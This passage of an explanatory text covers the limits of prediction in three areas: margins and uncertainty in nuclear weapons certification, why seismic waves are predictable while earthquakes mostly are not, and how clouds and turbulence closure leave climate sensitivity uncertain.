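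Engineers usually estimate the uncertainty in a result R from its sensitivity to each input x. A small error δx changes the result by about (∂R/∂x)δx. This works if R changes smoothly with x, but some processes either happen or don't. Eardley and colleagues give the example of a petrol engine, where x is the energy of the spark and R is the energy released in the cylinder. Above a certain spark energy, the fuel burns and R hardly depends on x. Just below that threshold, R drops steeply. They call this drop a *cliff* and the whole ignition process a *gate*. Energy conservation limits the work an engine can get from a cylinder of fuel, but it doesn't determine whether the fuel will ignite.

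Let x₀ be the spark energy the designers intended, U the uncertainty in it, and x_th the threshold. The margin is

M = x₀ − U − x_th.

Suppose an ignition system should deliver 50 units of energy, give or take 10, and the fuel needs 20. The margin M is then 50 − 10 − 20 = 20, and dividing it by the uncertainty U of 10 gives M/U = 2. Some engineers define the margin as x₀ − x_th, which here is 50 − 20 = 30 and makes the ratio 3 for the same system, so a ratio means little unless the definition of margin is given.

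How large M/U has to be depends on the tails of the distribution, meaning how often x is very far from its intended value. If U is an absolute limit on the error, any positive margin is enough. If the errors follow a bell curve and U is its standard deviation, a ratio of 2 gives better than 99.8% reliability. Eardley and colleagues warn that the ratio must be much larger for a distribution with long tails, such as the Lorentzian, which is also bell-shaped but falls off far more slowly. The table gives the chance that x falls below the threshold in each case. For the Lorentzian, U is half the width of the peak at half its height.

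| M/U | Chance of failure, bell curve | Chance of failure, Lorentzian |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3% | 15% |
| 2 | 0.13% | 10% |
| 5 | about 1 in a billion | 5% |
| 10 | practically zero | 3% |

In briefings on specific weapons, the laboratories reported ratios between 2 and 10 for most of the possible failures they had studied. These ratios are all reassuring if errors follow a bell curve, but none is if they follow a Lorentzian. The Lorentzian is an extreme case, and real errors probably don't follow it. But there are too few data on the nuclear parts of a warhead to determine the shape of the distribution, so the laboratories estimate it from simulations and expert judgement. Eardley and colleagues describe a long tail in everyday terms as the chance that something is "broken". A cracked spark plug is an example, and a better model of how spark plugs normally behave would not show how often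 one is cracked.

One component had an unsatisfactory ratio, so the laboratories changed its design, which greatly improved its margin but made another component slightly worse. Such a change can increase U as well as M, because the modified weapon differs from the one that was tested. Environmental rules and other obstacles have made the original specifications impossible to reproduce, so the laboratories can't avoid this problem by rebuilding every weapon exactly as it was first built, as some people had hoped.

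A warhead has to pass through a series of gates. The laboratories treated the gates as independent, assuming that a warhead that barely passed one would reach the next in the same condition as one that passed easily. If a warhead had a 99.87% chance of passing each of ten independent gates, its chance of passing all ten would be about 98.7%. The true figure is lower if barely passing one gate makes the next harder to pass, and Eardley and colleagues recommended checking this by carrying the uncertainties through the whole sequence.

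They also considered whether weapons might behave chaotically, so that differences too small to control would change the result. Past explosions could not settle this, because no one had exploded a series of identical weapons. Simulations help somewhat, because their results start to vary erratically as conditions approach a cliff. They are therefore useful for locating cliffs but less dependable close to them.

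### What past tests can support

The United States carried out about a thousand underground tests, but they covered many kinds of weapon and had many purposes, and few examined the same function in the same type of weapon. Most instruments recorded overall results, such as the total yield. A calculation can get the yield right because its errors cancel, much as an equation-of-state table can match a shock experiment and still give the wrong temperature.

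Weapons calculations have also contained "knobs", factors that designers adjust to make the results agree with past tests. A knob stands in for physics that nobody has fully worked out. The constant damping coefficient that Oliver and colleagues fitted to their lighter masses was such a knob, and it was unreliable for a heavier mass. Eardley and colleagues reported that better physical understanding had reduced one of the main knobs in weapons design. They wanted its uncertainty below about 5% "over all regimes", a much stronger demand than agreement with the tests used to set it.

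They also used the test record to measure how often the experts were wrong. From informal conversations at the laboratories, they estimated that about 24 of nearly 1,200 tests had surprised the people who planned them, either by giving an unexpected yield or by exploding when they should not have. The rate is 2%, or 2.3% with the official total of 1,054 tests. For comparison, NASA once put the chance of a fatal Space Shuttle crash at one in 100,000, but the actual rate was between one and two in a hundred.

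Eardley and colleagues thought that 2% probably overstates the danger for today's weapons, because the laboratories tested and studied these more thoroughly than older ones. But 2% may also be too low, because the experts who achieved that record regularly saw the results of their predictions and could correct their mistakes, while their successors can't check predictions against full nuclear explosions. The figure of 24 was also an estimate from conversation, and the review called for a historian to replace it with a proper count.

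QMU can't reveal a failure mode that nobody has listed. Eardley and colleagues acknowledged this but argued that "unknown unknowns" should not stop the work, because designers by then understood nearly everything about existing weapons at least qualitatively. The designers of Bravo may also have understood lithium-7 qualitatively, but they lacked accurate quantitative data on it.

A National Academies committee that reviewed QMU in 2009 judged it a sound and valuable framework. It also listed serious unsolved problems, including physical processes that the calculations represented crudely or omitted, and too little attention to experiments that could check the calculations. A second National Academies committee concluded in 2012 that the United States could keep its existing weapons safe and reliable without nuclear explosions, provided the government paid for the necessary science and staff.

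### Ageing plutonium

A warhead's plutonium core, called a *pit*, changes slowly with age because plutonium is radioactive. Physicists can calculate the decay very accurately. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,100 years, so about 0.14% of it decays in fifty years. But each decay knocks neighbouring atoms out of place and leaves a helium atom in the metal, and physicists can't calculate from the decay law how this changes the metal's strength or density. Those are constitutive properties, which the laboratories have to measure.

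JASON's *Plutonium Aging* (2026) defines a pit's lifetime as the age at which the loss of margin becomes unacceptable. The lifetime therefore differs from one weapon to another, even if the plutonium is the same, because a weapon that starts with a larger margin can tolerate more change in the metal.

Before 2010, tests on plutonium as old as that in the stockpile found no deterioration in the properties that matter for performance. One reason is that displaced atoms partly settle back into place. After 2010, researchers began to see some effects in both old plutonium and artificially aged samples. In 2021, the US government began a ten-year research plan. Five years later, JASON found that the properties were changing gradually, but not enough to cast doubt on present performance.

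Artificial ageing lets researchers study plutonium that is effectively older than any in a warhead, but it also requires extrapolation. Decades' worth of radiation damage builds up in a few years, so the displaced atoms have less time to settle back. Researchers can check the method against naturally aged metal up to the age of the oldest plutonium available. Beyond that age, they rely on the theory of how the damage heals.

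JASON wants the next experiments to match more closely the conditions that plutonium experiences in a weapon. Subcritical experiments can reproduce some of these conditions by compressing plutonium with chemical explosives, without starting a self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction. A new facility for them is behind schedule, and JASON urged the government to begin using it before 2030 if possible and by 2035 at the latest. JASON was wary of using statistics to look for signs of ageing in old test data, because the tests weren't designed for that purpose, and it called some such analyses "multivariate, difficult, and risky".

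### The debate about resuming tests

In October 2025 President Donald Trump announced he had ordered the testing of nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. A few days later his energy secretary, Chris Wright, said the tests under discussion would not involve nuclear explosions. Robert O'Brien, a former national security adviser to Trump, had argued in 2024 that the United States should test new weapons in the real world and not rely only on computer models. Opponents reply that other countries would then test too and learn more from it than the United States would. The United States has carried out 1,054 nuclear tests and China about 45.

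More tests would do little to establish reliability statistically. To show with 95% confidence that a type of weapon works at least 99% of the time, the laboratories would need to explode about 300 weapons of that type without a failure. Eardley and colleagues considered the existing data too sparse for confident statistics and said that resuming testing could not change that.

A single test can still expose a mistake that affects every weapon of the same type, as Bravo did with lithium-7. The case for testing is therefore stronger for a new design than for the present American stockpile, whose designs derive from weapons that the laboratories tested before 1992. The open questions about the stockpile are mostly about how age and replacement parts have changed the weapons since then. Without a nuclear explosion, experimenters can study many of those changes one at a time, but they cannot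 observe the combined effect on a complete warhead.

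## Why seismic waves are predictable and earthquakes mostly are not

Seismologists can calculate when an earthquake's waves will reach a recording station thousands of kilometres away, usually to within a few seconds, but not when the next large earthquake will begin, even on a fault they have watched for decades. Momentum and energy are conserved in both cases. But calculating a wave's arrival time requires only a few material constants, which seismologists can measure, whereas the start of an earthquake depends on friction and stress several kilometres underground.

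### From momentum to waves

Picture a thin slab of rock, with faces of one unit of area, lying between x and x + dx. Let u be the distance the slab has moved from its rest position, σ the stress on its faces and ρ its density. The net force on the slab is the difference in stress between its two faces, (∂σ/∂x)dx, and its mass is ρdx. Conservation of momentum therefore gives

ρ ∂²u/∂t² = ∂σ/∂x.

This equation has two unknowns, u and σ, and it applies equally to granite and honey. The constitutive relation that completes it is Hooke's law, which makes the stress proportional to the strain: σ = M ∂u/∂x, where M is the stiffness. Substituting gives the wave equation,

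∂²u/∂t² = (M/ρ) ∂²u/∂x².

A disturbance of any shape satisfies this equation if it travels at the speed √(M/ρ) without changing its shape.

The stiffness M depends on which way the rock moves. If it moves sideways to the wave's direction of travel, each slab changes its shape but not its volume, and M is the shear modulus G. If it moves back and forth along the direction of travel, each slab changes both its volume and its shape, and M is K + 4G/3, where K is the bulk modulus, the resistance to a change in volume. The two wave speeds are therefore

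v_P = √((K + 4G/3)/ρ) and v_S = √(G/ρ).

The P (primary) wave always travels faster than the S (secondary) wave. In rock with K = 50 GPa, G = 30 GPa and a density of 2,700 kg/m³, their speeds are about 5.8 and 3.3 km/s. At a station 60 km from an earthquake, the P wave arrives after 10.4 seconds and the S wave after 18.0, a gap of 7.6 seconds. The gap grows by one second for every 7.9 km, so seismologists can calculate the distance to an earthquake from a single station's recording.

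Hooke's law is reliable here because the strains are tiny. The strain in a passing wave equals the ground's speed divided by the wave's speed, so ground moving at a millimetre per second in a P wave strains the rock by less than two parts in ten million. Close to a large earthquake, the strains are much greater, and Hooke's law no longer holds in soft soil.

### Weighing the inside of the Earth

K and G are different deep in the Earth than in surface rock. Seismologists can work out the wave speeds at each depth from the travel times of waves that have passed through it, so they don't need to extrapolate K and G from laboratory samples. S waves do not cross the outer core, and since v_S is zero only if G is zero, the outer core must be liquid.

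The wave speeds calculated from travel times give the ratio K/ρ, which equals v_P² − (4/3)v_S². They cannot give the density ρ by themselves, because doubling K, G and ρ together leaves both speeds unchanged. In 1923 Erskine Williamson and Leason Adams used K/ρ to calculate how much the weight above each layer compresses it. They found that compression alone could not make ordinary rock dense enough to account for the Earth's mass, so the centre had to contain something heavier, presumably iron.

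Two measurements of the whole planet narrow the possibilities further. The Earth's mass gives an average density of about 5.5 g/cm³, roughly twice that of surface rock. Its moment of inertia, which measures how hard it is to change the planet's spin, is 0.33 times its mass times its radius squared. A uniform sphere would have 0.40, so the mass must be concentrated towards the centre. Very large earthquakes also make the whole Earth oscillate, with a longest period of about 54 minutes. Gravity helps restore the planet's shape, so the periods of these oscillations depend on the density as well as on the ratios.

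In 1981 Adam Dziewonski and Don Anderson combined all of this in the preliminary reference Earth model (PREM), a table of density, wave speeds and pressure at every depth. They fitted it to about 1,000 oscillation periods, 500 averaged travel times, and the Earth's mass and moment of inertia. The estimate of about 360 GPa for the pressure at the Earth's centre comes from this kind of model. A P wave takes about 13 minutes to reach a station a quarter of the way round the world, and it usually arrives within two or three seconds of the time calculated from PREM and its successors, an error of less than half a per cent. Most of the error arises because these models give one average value for each depth, whereas the mantle has hotter and colder regions.

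A neural network can also learn how the waves behave. Esmail, Russell and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Forecasting of three-Component Seismograms Using Transformer Architectures*, trained a model on simulated recordings and used it to predict the rest of a recording from its earlier part. It reproduced many features of the later waves for a wide range of earthquake sizes and distances. Its predictions were stable only if the earlier part included the S wave's arrival and continued after it for about as long as the gap between the P and S arrivals. Because the recordings were simulated, the test did not measure how well the model would do with real ones.

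### A few seconds of warning

Earthquake early warning works because P waves travel faster than the more damaging S waves, and radio signals travel much faster than both. Suppose a shallow earthquake starts 60 km from a city and 10 km from the nearest seismometer. The P wave reaches the seismometer after 1.7 seconds. If the computers then need five seconds to locate the earthquake and send an alert, the city has about 11 seconds before the S wave arrives. Anyone within about 22 km of the earthquake gets the alert after the S wave has reached them.

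The system works only once an earthquake has begun, and the earthquake's size is harder to determine than its location because the fault may still be breaking. The magnitude 9.0 earthquake off Tohoku in Japan on 11 March 2011 took more than two minutes to break its fault. About three minutes after it started, the Japan Meteorological Agency put it at magnitude 7.9, which corresponds to about one forty-fifth of the true energy. As a result, the wave heights in the agency's first tsunami warnings were too low.

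### Why rupture is different

A fault stays locked until the stress along it overcomes friction, so an earthquake, like the weapons processes that have a cliff, depends on a threshold. What follows depends on how friction changes once the fault moves. In laboratory experiments on rock, the friction coefficient f at a steady sliding speed V follows

f = f₀ + (a − b) ln(V/V₀),

where f₀ is the friction at a reference speed V₀, and a and b are measured constants. If b is larger than a, friction falls as the fault speeds up, and sliding can run away. But a small sliding patch is held back by the rock around it. The slip becomes unstable only when the patch grows to a length of roughly

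L = G d/((b − a)N),

where N is the pressure holding the two sides together and d is the distance the fault must slide before friction adjusts to a new speed.

Most experiments use samples from a few centimetres to about a metre across. With typical values (b − a of 0.004, N of 100 million pascals and d of a hundredth of a millimetre), L is less than a metre. A real fault has a rougher surface and a thick layer of crushed rock, so d could be larger. If it were one millimetre, L would be 75 metres. This matters for prediction because instruments at the surface might detect a large patch sliding slowly before an earthquake, but not one the size of a table.

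Nobody can measure the stress where earthquakes start, either. Near Parkfield, California, scientists drilled about 3 km down into the San Andreas fault, but the section that breaks in earthquakes there is about 3 to 8 km deep. Seismologists can estimate how much one earthquake changed the stress on nearby faults, but without knowing the total stress on those faults and their strength, they can't tell how close they are to slipping.

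According to the Gutenberg-Richter law, a pattern found in earthquake records worldwide, earthquakes become about ten times rarer with each one-unit increase in magnitude. One explanation is that large earthquakes begin the same way as small ones and happen to keep growing. Whether a rupture continues would then depend on the stress and strength of each patch of the fault it reaches, much as the strength of a glass rod depends on its worst crack.

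### The slip budget

Seismologists can still say something about a fault's long-run behaviour by accounting for its slip. If the plates on either side move past each other at a speed v, then over a time T

vT = slip in earthquakes + slow creep + increase in the slip deficit.

The *slip deficit* is how far the locked part of the fault has fallen behind the plates. Rock can store only a limited amount of strain, so the deficit cannot grow forever. Over a long enough time, its effect on the average slip rate becomes negligible, and earthquakes and creep together must match the plate speed v. If each earthquake slips by D, the average time between them therefore cannot be shorter than D/v.

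*The Parkfield, California, Earthquake Prediction Experiment* (Bakun and Lindh, 1985) assumes a loading rate of 2.8 cm a year and a slip of 60 cm per earthquake. At those values, such earthquakes cannot happen more often than about once every 21 years on average. They could be much rarer if the fault creeps or if larger earthquakes account for some of the slip. Their timing also remains uncertain, because a fault can accumulate a slip deficit for decades and then release any part of it.

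### The Parkfield forecast

Earthquakes of about magnitude 6 struck Parkfield in 1857, 1881, 1901, 1922, 1934 and 1966, an average of about 22 years apart. The last two started in the same place, broke the fault in the same direction and each came 17 minutes after a magnitude 5.1 foreshock. Bakun and Lindh proposed that the fault fails whenever the stress reaches a fixed level, and that something occasionally sets it off early, as in 1934. Their model did not allow for late earthquakes. They left out the 1934 earthquake, fitted a straight line to the dates of the other five and forecast the next for 1988.0 ± 5.2 years, with 95% confidence.

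They also hoped to record the start of the earthquake. An irrigation pipe across the fault had broken nine hours before the 1966 earthquake, and laboratory work suggested that some slip should occur before an earthquake, though nobody knew how much or when. The US Geological Survey and its partners installed instruments across the area, including lasers that could detect a one-millimetre change in distance over several kilometres.

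The earthquake came on 28 September 2004, more than eleven years after the window closed. It broke the expected section of fault and had the expected magnitude of 6.0, but it started at the other end and ran in the opposite direction, with no magnitude 5 foreshock. Harris and Arrowsmith (2006), in *Introduction to the Special Issue on the 2004 Parkfield Earthquake*, report that the instruments recorded nothing statistically unusual beforehand. The slip that started the earthquake probably covered less than 30 metres of the fault and was smaller than a magnitude 2.2 earthquake. The main earthquake was about 500,000 times as large.

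The slip budget explains why the date was so far off. At 2.8 cm a year, the deficit since 1966 reached the 60 cm of a typical Parkfield earthquake by about 1988 and about 107 cm by 2004. If the fault failed at a fixed stress, it should have broken long before 2004. If each earthquake released the whole deficit, the 2004 earthquake should have been much larger. Harris and Arrowsmith conclude that neither rule works at Parkfield. Stress from a nearby earthquake in 1983 may have delayed the Parkfield earthquake, but only by a few years. Slow slip after the 2004 earthquake released about as much as the earthquake itself, but the fault's total slip still lagged behind the motion of the plates. Much larger earthquakes, such as one of magnitude 7.9 in 1857, probably make up most of the difference.

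Success would not have proved much either. If Parkfield earthquakes happened at random, once every 22 years on average, there would have been about a 30% chance of one between the forecast's publication and its deadline, and about an 18% chance of a wait of at least 38 years. In *The 2004 Parkfield Earthquake, the 1985 Prediction, and Characteristic Earthquakes*, David Jackson and Yan Kagan say they consider the forecast too vague to count as a prediction. They also say that the idea behind it, that each fault section repeats its own typical earthquake, has failed comprehensive tests but is still widely used.

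### The argument over prediction

By 1997, four years after the Parkfield deadline, some seismologists had given up on prediction. In *Earthquakes cannot be predicted*, Geller, Jackson and colleagues (1997) argued that any small earthquake has some chance of growing into a large one, and that whether it does depends on details of the Earth's interior too fine to measure. In *Earthquake prediction*, a review with 630 references, Geller (1997) added that more than a century of research had produced no obvious successes and no reliable warning signs.

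Max Wyss replied that this did not make earthquakes completely unpredictable. The objection in the exchange that includes *Cannot earthquakes be predicted?* (Jackson and Kagan, 1997) was that seismologists should keep studying how faults prepare to break and testing prediction claims statistically. In 1999 *Nature* hosted a seven-week debate on the subject, in which some contributors blamed the failures of prediction on sparse observations and too little investment.

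The two sides were partly talking about different things. *How to quantify earthquake predictability?* (Zhuang and Sornette, 2026) defines predictability as how much knowledge of the past reduces uncertainty about the future, compared with complete randomness. For a given average rate of earthquakes, uncertainty is greatest if they happen independently of one another. Real earthquakes cluster, so they are predictable to some degree even if nobody can name the date of the next one. In California, for example, roughly one earthquake in twenty is followed by a larger one nearby within a few days. That is far above the usual risk, but an evacuation order based on it would be wrong about nineteen times out of twenty.

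Geller's argument that earthquakes depend on details we cannot measure is strongest when applied to predictions of an individual earthquake's date and size. The 2004 Parkfield earthquake started small, which fits the argument well, but one earthquake cannot rule out larger warning signs elsewhere.

### Tohoku

Before 2011, Japan's Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion estimated a 99% chance of an earthquake of about magnitude 7.5 off Miyagi, part of the Tohoku coast, within 30 years. It expected about magnitude 8 if the rupture also spread to the neighbouring area near the ocean trench. The earthquake of March 2011 ruptured several of the agency's forecast zones at once and reached magnitude 9.0, releasing about 30 times the energy of a magnitude 8. The tsunami left more than 18,000 people dead or missing.

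The slip budget did not rule out such an earthquake. The plates there converge at about 8 cm a year, so if they were fully locked, ten metres of slip deficit would build up in 125 years. That much slip, averaged over a fault area of 500 by 200 km, is enough for an earthquake of about magnitude 9. The known earthquakes of recent centuries accounted for only part of the plate motion, and many seismologists assumed that the rest was creep. Geologists had also traced sand from a tsunami in 869 several kilometres inland, but the official estimates did not yet include an earthquake of that kind.

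The forecasters had treated the largest earthquake in a few centuries of records as roughly the largest possible. To get an upper limit from the budget instead, they would have had to assume the worst case, as in the atmospheric-ignition calculation, and treat the whole fault as locked. Engineers could have used that limit to design sea walls, although it would not have shown that a large earthquake was coming in 2011.

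### Testing statistical forecasts

Most short-term forecasts now use the *epidemic-type aftershock sequence* (ETAS) model, in which every earthquake can trigger others. It gives the expected rate of earthquakes at time t as

λ(t) = μ + Σ A e^(α(mᵢ − m₀)) g(t − tᵢ).

Here μ is a constant background rate, and the sum runs over all earlier earthquakes, with magnitudes mᵢ and times tᵢ. The smallest magnitude counted is m₀. Larger earthquakes trigger more aftershocks, and the fitted constants A and α set how many. The function g falls off roughly in proportion to 1/time, so there are about a tenth as many aftershocks on the tenth day as on the first. These rules come from earthquake records rather than from a conservation law. The model draws each new earthquake's magnitude from the Gutenberg-Richter law, regardless of what came before.

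Between August 2007 and August 2018, the Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability ran 27 forecasting models for California automatically, so nobody could adjust a forecast after seeing the outcome. *Select earthquake forecasting models demonstrate consistency with decadal prospective observations in California* compares more than 50,000 of their next-day forecasts with 597 earthquakes of magnitude 3.95 or more. About a quarter of the models were consistent with the number of earthquakes, two-thirds with their locations and 95% with their magnitudes. The magnitude test is the least demanding, because a model can pass by getting the proportion of large earthquakes right without predicting which ones will be large.

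The trial provides much less evidence about damaging earthquakes. In their supplementary material, Bayona, Serafini and colleagues compare forecasts for magnitude 4.95 and above over two periods, which contained only seven and six such earthquakes. A separate Californian trial, from 2011 to 2020, tested long-term forecasts against 40 earthquakes. Some models had looked better than an older benchmark on past data, but none was significantly more informative about the earthquakes that followed.

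### Machine-learning forecasts

Neural networks have so far improved earthquake forecasts only modestly. *EPBench* (2025) compares ETAS with four kinds of network on short-term prediction. ETAS caught more than 90% of the earthquakes in most cases, but about 90% of its alarms were false. The networks raised fewer false alarms but missed more earthquakes. These results are a poor basis for ranking them, because ETAS forecasts rates, and a user can reduce its false alarms, while missing more earthquakes, by raising the rate that triggers an alarm.

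*EarthquakeNPP* (Stockman, Lawson and Werner, 2024) instead scored models by the probability they gave to what happened. None of the five neural models it tested on Californian records outperformed ETAS overall. The networks did relatively well in quiet periods, when ETAS assumes a constant background rate, and worst after large earthquakes. They did not use magnitude, and some used only the previous 20 earthquakes. *EarthquakeNPP* also reports that an earlier machine-learning benchmark for Japan left out November 2010 to December 2011 as an outlier, which removed the Tohoku earthquake and its aftershocks.

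Zhu (2026), in *Earthquake Aftershock Forecasting using Conditional Generative Models*, had more success with QuakeGen, a network that generates maps of future earthquakes much as image generators produce pictures. Zhu compared it with the model behind the US Geological Survey's public aftershock forecasts on 80 earthquakes from 2024 and 2025 that were not in its training data, and with ETAS on daily forecasts for two parts of southern California. The table gives the information gain per earthquake, which measures how much better a forecast locates earthquakes than one that spreads them evenly over the map. A gain of 0.69 means the forecast gave the places where earthquakes occurred twice the probability that the even forecast did.

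| Forecast | Standard model | QuakeGen |
|---|---|---|
| Aftershocks worldwide, first 3 hours | 2.23 | 3.65 |
| Aftershocks worldwide, first 30 days | 0.99 | 1.64 |
| Southern California, next day | 1.49 (ETAS) | 1.66 |
| Southern California, next 7 days | 1.33 (ETAS) | 1.64 |

In the first row, QuakeGen puts roughly four times as much probability in the right places as the standard model does. Aftershocks line up along the broken fault, and QuakeGen can infer the fault's direction from the first hour and a half of aftershocks, while the standard model spreads them in a broad circle. The advantage over ETAS is smaller. It is also harder to interpret, because Zhu gave QuakeGen a map of where earthquakes had happened during the training years, whereas the ETAS version assumed the same background rate everywhere.

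QuakeGen also learned the usual decline in aftershocks without being given a formula for it. But it underestimated both the rupture length and the number of aftershocks for the largest earthquake in the test, a magnitude 8.8 off Kamchatka in Russia. Such earthquakes are rare in the training data. Zhu considers predicting a main earthquake far harder than forecasting its aftershocks, because there is little clear signal beforehand for a model to use.

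Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling-law-informed neural point processes for earthquake sequence forecasting*, combined the two approaches by feeding quantities from ETAS into a neural network. On an Italian earthquake sequence from 2016 and 2017, the combination forecast the timing of earthquakes of magnitude 3 and above better than either ETAS or a network alone, provided its input also included smaller earthquakes. It did not consistently improve on the Gutenberg-Richter law in forecasting magnitudes, so it could not reliably predict which of the next earthquakes would be large. The network used only the times and magnitudes of past earthquakes, so other measurements might still help.

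## What energy balance fixes in climate projections and what clouds leave open

Conservation of energy, together with the known properties of carbon dioxide, gives a first estimate that doubling atmospheric carbon dioxide from its pre-industrial level would warm the Earth by about 1.2°C. The real figure is probably more than twice that, because warming also changes water vapour, ice and clouds. Clouds are the hardest to predict, since most are too small for climate models to calculate directly.

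### The planet's energy budget

The Earth receives about 340 watts per square metre (W/m²) of sunlight, averaged over its whole surface and over day and night. Clouds, airborne particles and bright surfaces reflect around a third of it, according to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The Earth absorbs the other 240 W/m² or so, and at a steady temperature it must send the same amount back to space as infrared radiation. A body at absolute temperature T radiates σT⁴, where σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸, so 240 W/m² corresponds to 255 K, or −18 °C. The surface is about 33 K warmer than this on average because water vapour, carbon dioxide and other gases absorb the radiation it gives off, and much of what escapes to space comes from colder air higher up.

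Extra carbon dioxide raises the level from which radiation escapes. The air at the new level is colder and radiates less, so the Earth loses less energy than it absorbs. Climate scientists call this difference the *forcing*, and for doubled carbon dioxide it is about 3.9 W/m². Physicists calculate this number from laboratory measurements of how strongly carbon dioxide absorbs each infrared wavelength, because energy conservation doesn't determine it.

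The Earth then warms and radiates more. Bimpiri, Hocking and Mauritsen (2026), in *Climate models with moderate climate sensitivity best simulate the magnitude of Earth's energy imbalance*, write the imbalance between incoming and outgoing energy as follows (leaving out random variations in the weather):

N = F + λΔT.

Here N is the imbalance, F the forcing, ΔT the warming, and λ the change in the imbalance for each kelvin of warming. In a stable climate λ is negative, so warming gradually brings the imbalance back toward zero.

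If nothing changes except the temperature, λ follows from the radiation law. The slope of σT⁴ is 4σT³, or about 3.8 W/m² per kelvin at 255 K. More detailed calculations, which allow for variations in temperature with place and height, give the IPCC's value of 3.2. The imbalance then returns to zero when the Earth has warmed by 3.9/3.2, or about 1.2 K.

### Water vapour, ice and clouds

Warm air can hold more water vapour than cold air, and water vapour is itself a greenhouse gas. The Clausius-Clapeyron relation, which follows from thermodynamics, gives the rate at which the saturation pressure e of water vapour rises with temperature:

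de/dT = Le/(RT²).

L is the energy needed to evaporate a kilogram of water (2.5 million joules) and R is the gas constant for water vapour (461 joules per kilogram per kelvin). At 15 °C, e grows by 6.5% per kelvin, and by 7.2% near freezing. Climate scientists usually quote 7%.

This relation will hold in any future climate, but it sets only the maximum amount of vapour that air can hold. The actual amount depends on winds and rain. In 1967 Syukuro Manabe and Richard Wetherald assumed that relative humidity, the ratio of the actual vapour to the maximum, would not change at any height. Their model warmed by about 2.3 K when they doubled carbon dioxide.

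Each process that amplifies warming offsets part of the basic 3.2 W/m² per kelvin. The table adds them one at a time, using values from the IPCC's *The Earth's Energy Budget, Climate Feedbacks, and Climate Sensitivity* (2021). The upper air warms more than the surface and so radiates more heat to space. This partly cancels the water vapour effect, and the water vapour row includes both.

| Processes included | Extra energy lost per kelvin (W/m²) | Warming for doubled carbon dioxide |
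|---|---|---|
| Basic radiation only | 3.2 | 1.2 K |
| Water vapour (1.3) | 1.9 | 2.1 K |
| Melting snow and ice (0.35) | 1.55 | 2.5 K |
| Clouds, low end of the likely range (0.12) | 1.43 | 2.7 K |
| Clouds, high end of the likely range (0.72) | 0.83 | 4.7 K |

The last two rows are alternatives. They differ by only 0.6 W/m² per kelvin but by 2 K of warming, because dividing by a small number magnifies any uncertainty in it.

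In the earlier example of a mass on a spring, the damper could only remove energy, so energy conservation gave an upper bound on the speed. Changes in clouds, however, can either add to the warming or reduce it. Low clouds cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight, while high, thin clouds warm it by trapping infrared radiation, and the amount of each can increase or decrease as the climate changes. The basic figure of 1.2 K is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on the warming.

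The long-term warming from doubled carbon dioxide is called *equilibrium climate sensitivity*. The IPCC's best estimate is 3 K, with a likely range of 2.5 to 4 K. This range is narrower than the table suggests because the IPCC also used evidence from recorded warming and ancient climates. In *The Cloud Feedback Model Intercomparison Project (CFMIP) contribution to CMIP7*, Ceppi, Bodas-Salcedo and colleagues note that clouds have caused most of the differences in sensitivity between models in every generation since 1979.

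### Why averaging creates new unknowns

Global climate models apply the conservation laws to cells typically about 100 km wide. A thunderstorm may be 10 km across and a fair-weather cloud a few hundred metres, so modellers work with averages over much larger areas. But the laws contain products of quantities, and the average of a product generally differs from the product of the averages.

Suppose half the air in a cell rises at 1 m/s with an eastward wind of 8 m/s, while the other half sinks at 1 m/s with an eastward wind of 12 m/s. The sinking air carries more eastward momentum down than the rising air carries up. A calculation using only averages would miss this transfer because the average vertical speed is zero.

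Let u be the eastward wind and w the upward wind. Angle brackets mark an average over the cell, and a prime marks the difference from that average, so u = ⟨u⟩ + u′. The differences average to zero, which gives

⟨uw⟩ = ⟨u⟩⟨w⟩ + ⟨u′w′⟩.

In the example ⟨u′w′⟩ is −2 m²/s². For air of constant density ρ, ignoring friction, the Earth's rotation and the north-south direction, conservation of momentum is

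∂u/∂t + ∂(u²)/∂x + ∂(uw)/∂z = −(1/ρ) ∂p/∂x.

Averaging every term gives

∂⟨u⟩/∂t + ∂(⟨u⟩²)/∂x + ∂(⟨u⟩⟨w⟩)/∂z = −(1/ρ) ∂⟨p⟩/∂x − ∂⟨u′²⟩/∂x − ∂⟨u′w′⟩/∂z.

This is the original equation applied to the averages, plus two terms at the end made of products of fluctuations. To find ⟨u′w′⟩, one can subtract the averaged equation from the original, which leaves an equation for u′. Multiplying this by w′, multiplying the matching equation for w′ by u′, adding the two and averaging gives an exact result. If average conditions vary only with height and ⟨w⟩ is zero, it is

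∂⟨u′w′⟩/∂t = −⟨w′²⟩ ∂⟨u⟩/∂z − ∂⟨u′w′²⟩/∂z − (1/ρ)⟨u′ ∂p′/∂z + w′ ∂p′/∂x⟩.

The new equation contains ⟨w′²⟩, the triple product ⟨u′w′²⟩ and products involving pressure, none of which the averages determine. An equation for the triple product would contain products of four fluctuations, and so on. In three dimensions, averaging the momentum equations adds six unknown products of two velocity fluctuations, and the equations for those six contain ten products of three. There are always more unknowns than equations, however many equations one adds, and this is called the *closure problem*.

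The equations for a gas in a pipe also had one unknown too many, and the gas's equation of state supplied the missing relation. That relation is a property of the gas, so experimenters can measure it once and use it in any pipe. But ⟨u′w′⟩ depends on the flow itself and on the cell size the modeller chooses.

### Eddy viscosity

In 1877 the French physicist Joseph Boussinesq proposed treating turbulent eddies as if they were molecules. Molecules moving between layers of air carry momentum from the faster layer to the slower one, in proportion to the difference in speed. If eddies do the same,

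⟨u′w′⟩ = −K ∂⟨u⟩/∂z,

where K is the *eddy viscosity*. If the wind in the earlier example increases by 2 m/s for every 100 metres of height, a K of 100 m²/s gives the right transport of momentum. The corresponding figure for molecules in air is about 0.000015 m²/s.

Any value of K conserves momentum, because the momentum that leaves one layer enters the next, so modellers can't use the conservation law to choose the value. In 1925 Ludwig Prandtl suggested K = l²|∂⟨u⟩/∂z|, where l is roughly the distance an eddy travels before it mixes with its surroundings. Near the ground l is about 0.4 times the height, a number that comes from measurements.

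The comparison with molecules is imperfect because eddies come in every size up to the depth of the layer they stir, whereas the distance a molecule travels between collisions is tiny compared with the distance over which the wind changes. On a sunny afternoon, warm plumes can carry heat from the ground to a height of a kilometre or more through air they have already mixed almost evenly. A rule that makes heat flow in proportion to the local temperature difference, after allowing for the way air cools as it rises, gives almost no transport in this mixed air, so modellers usually add a separate term for the plumes.

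### Convection, clouds and tuning

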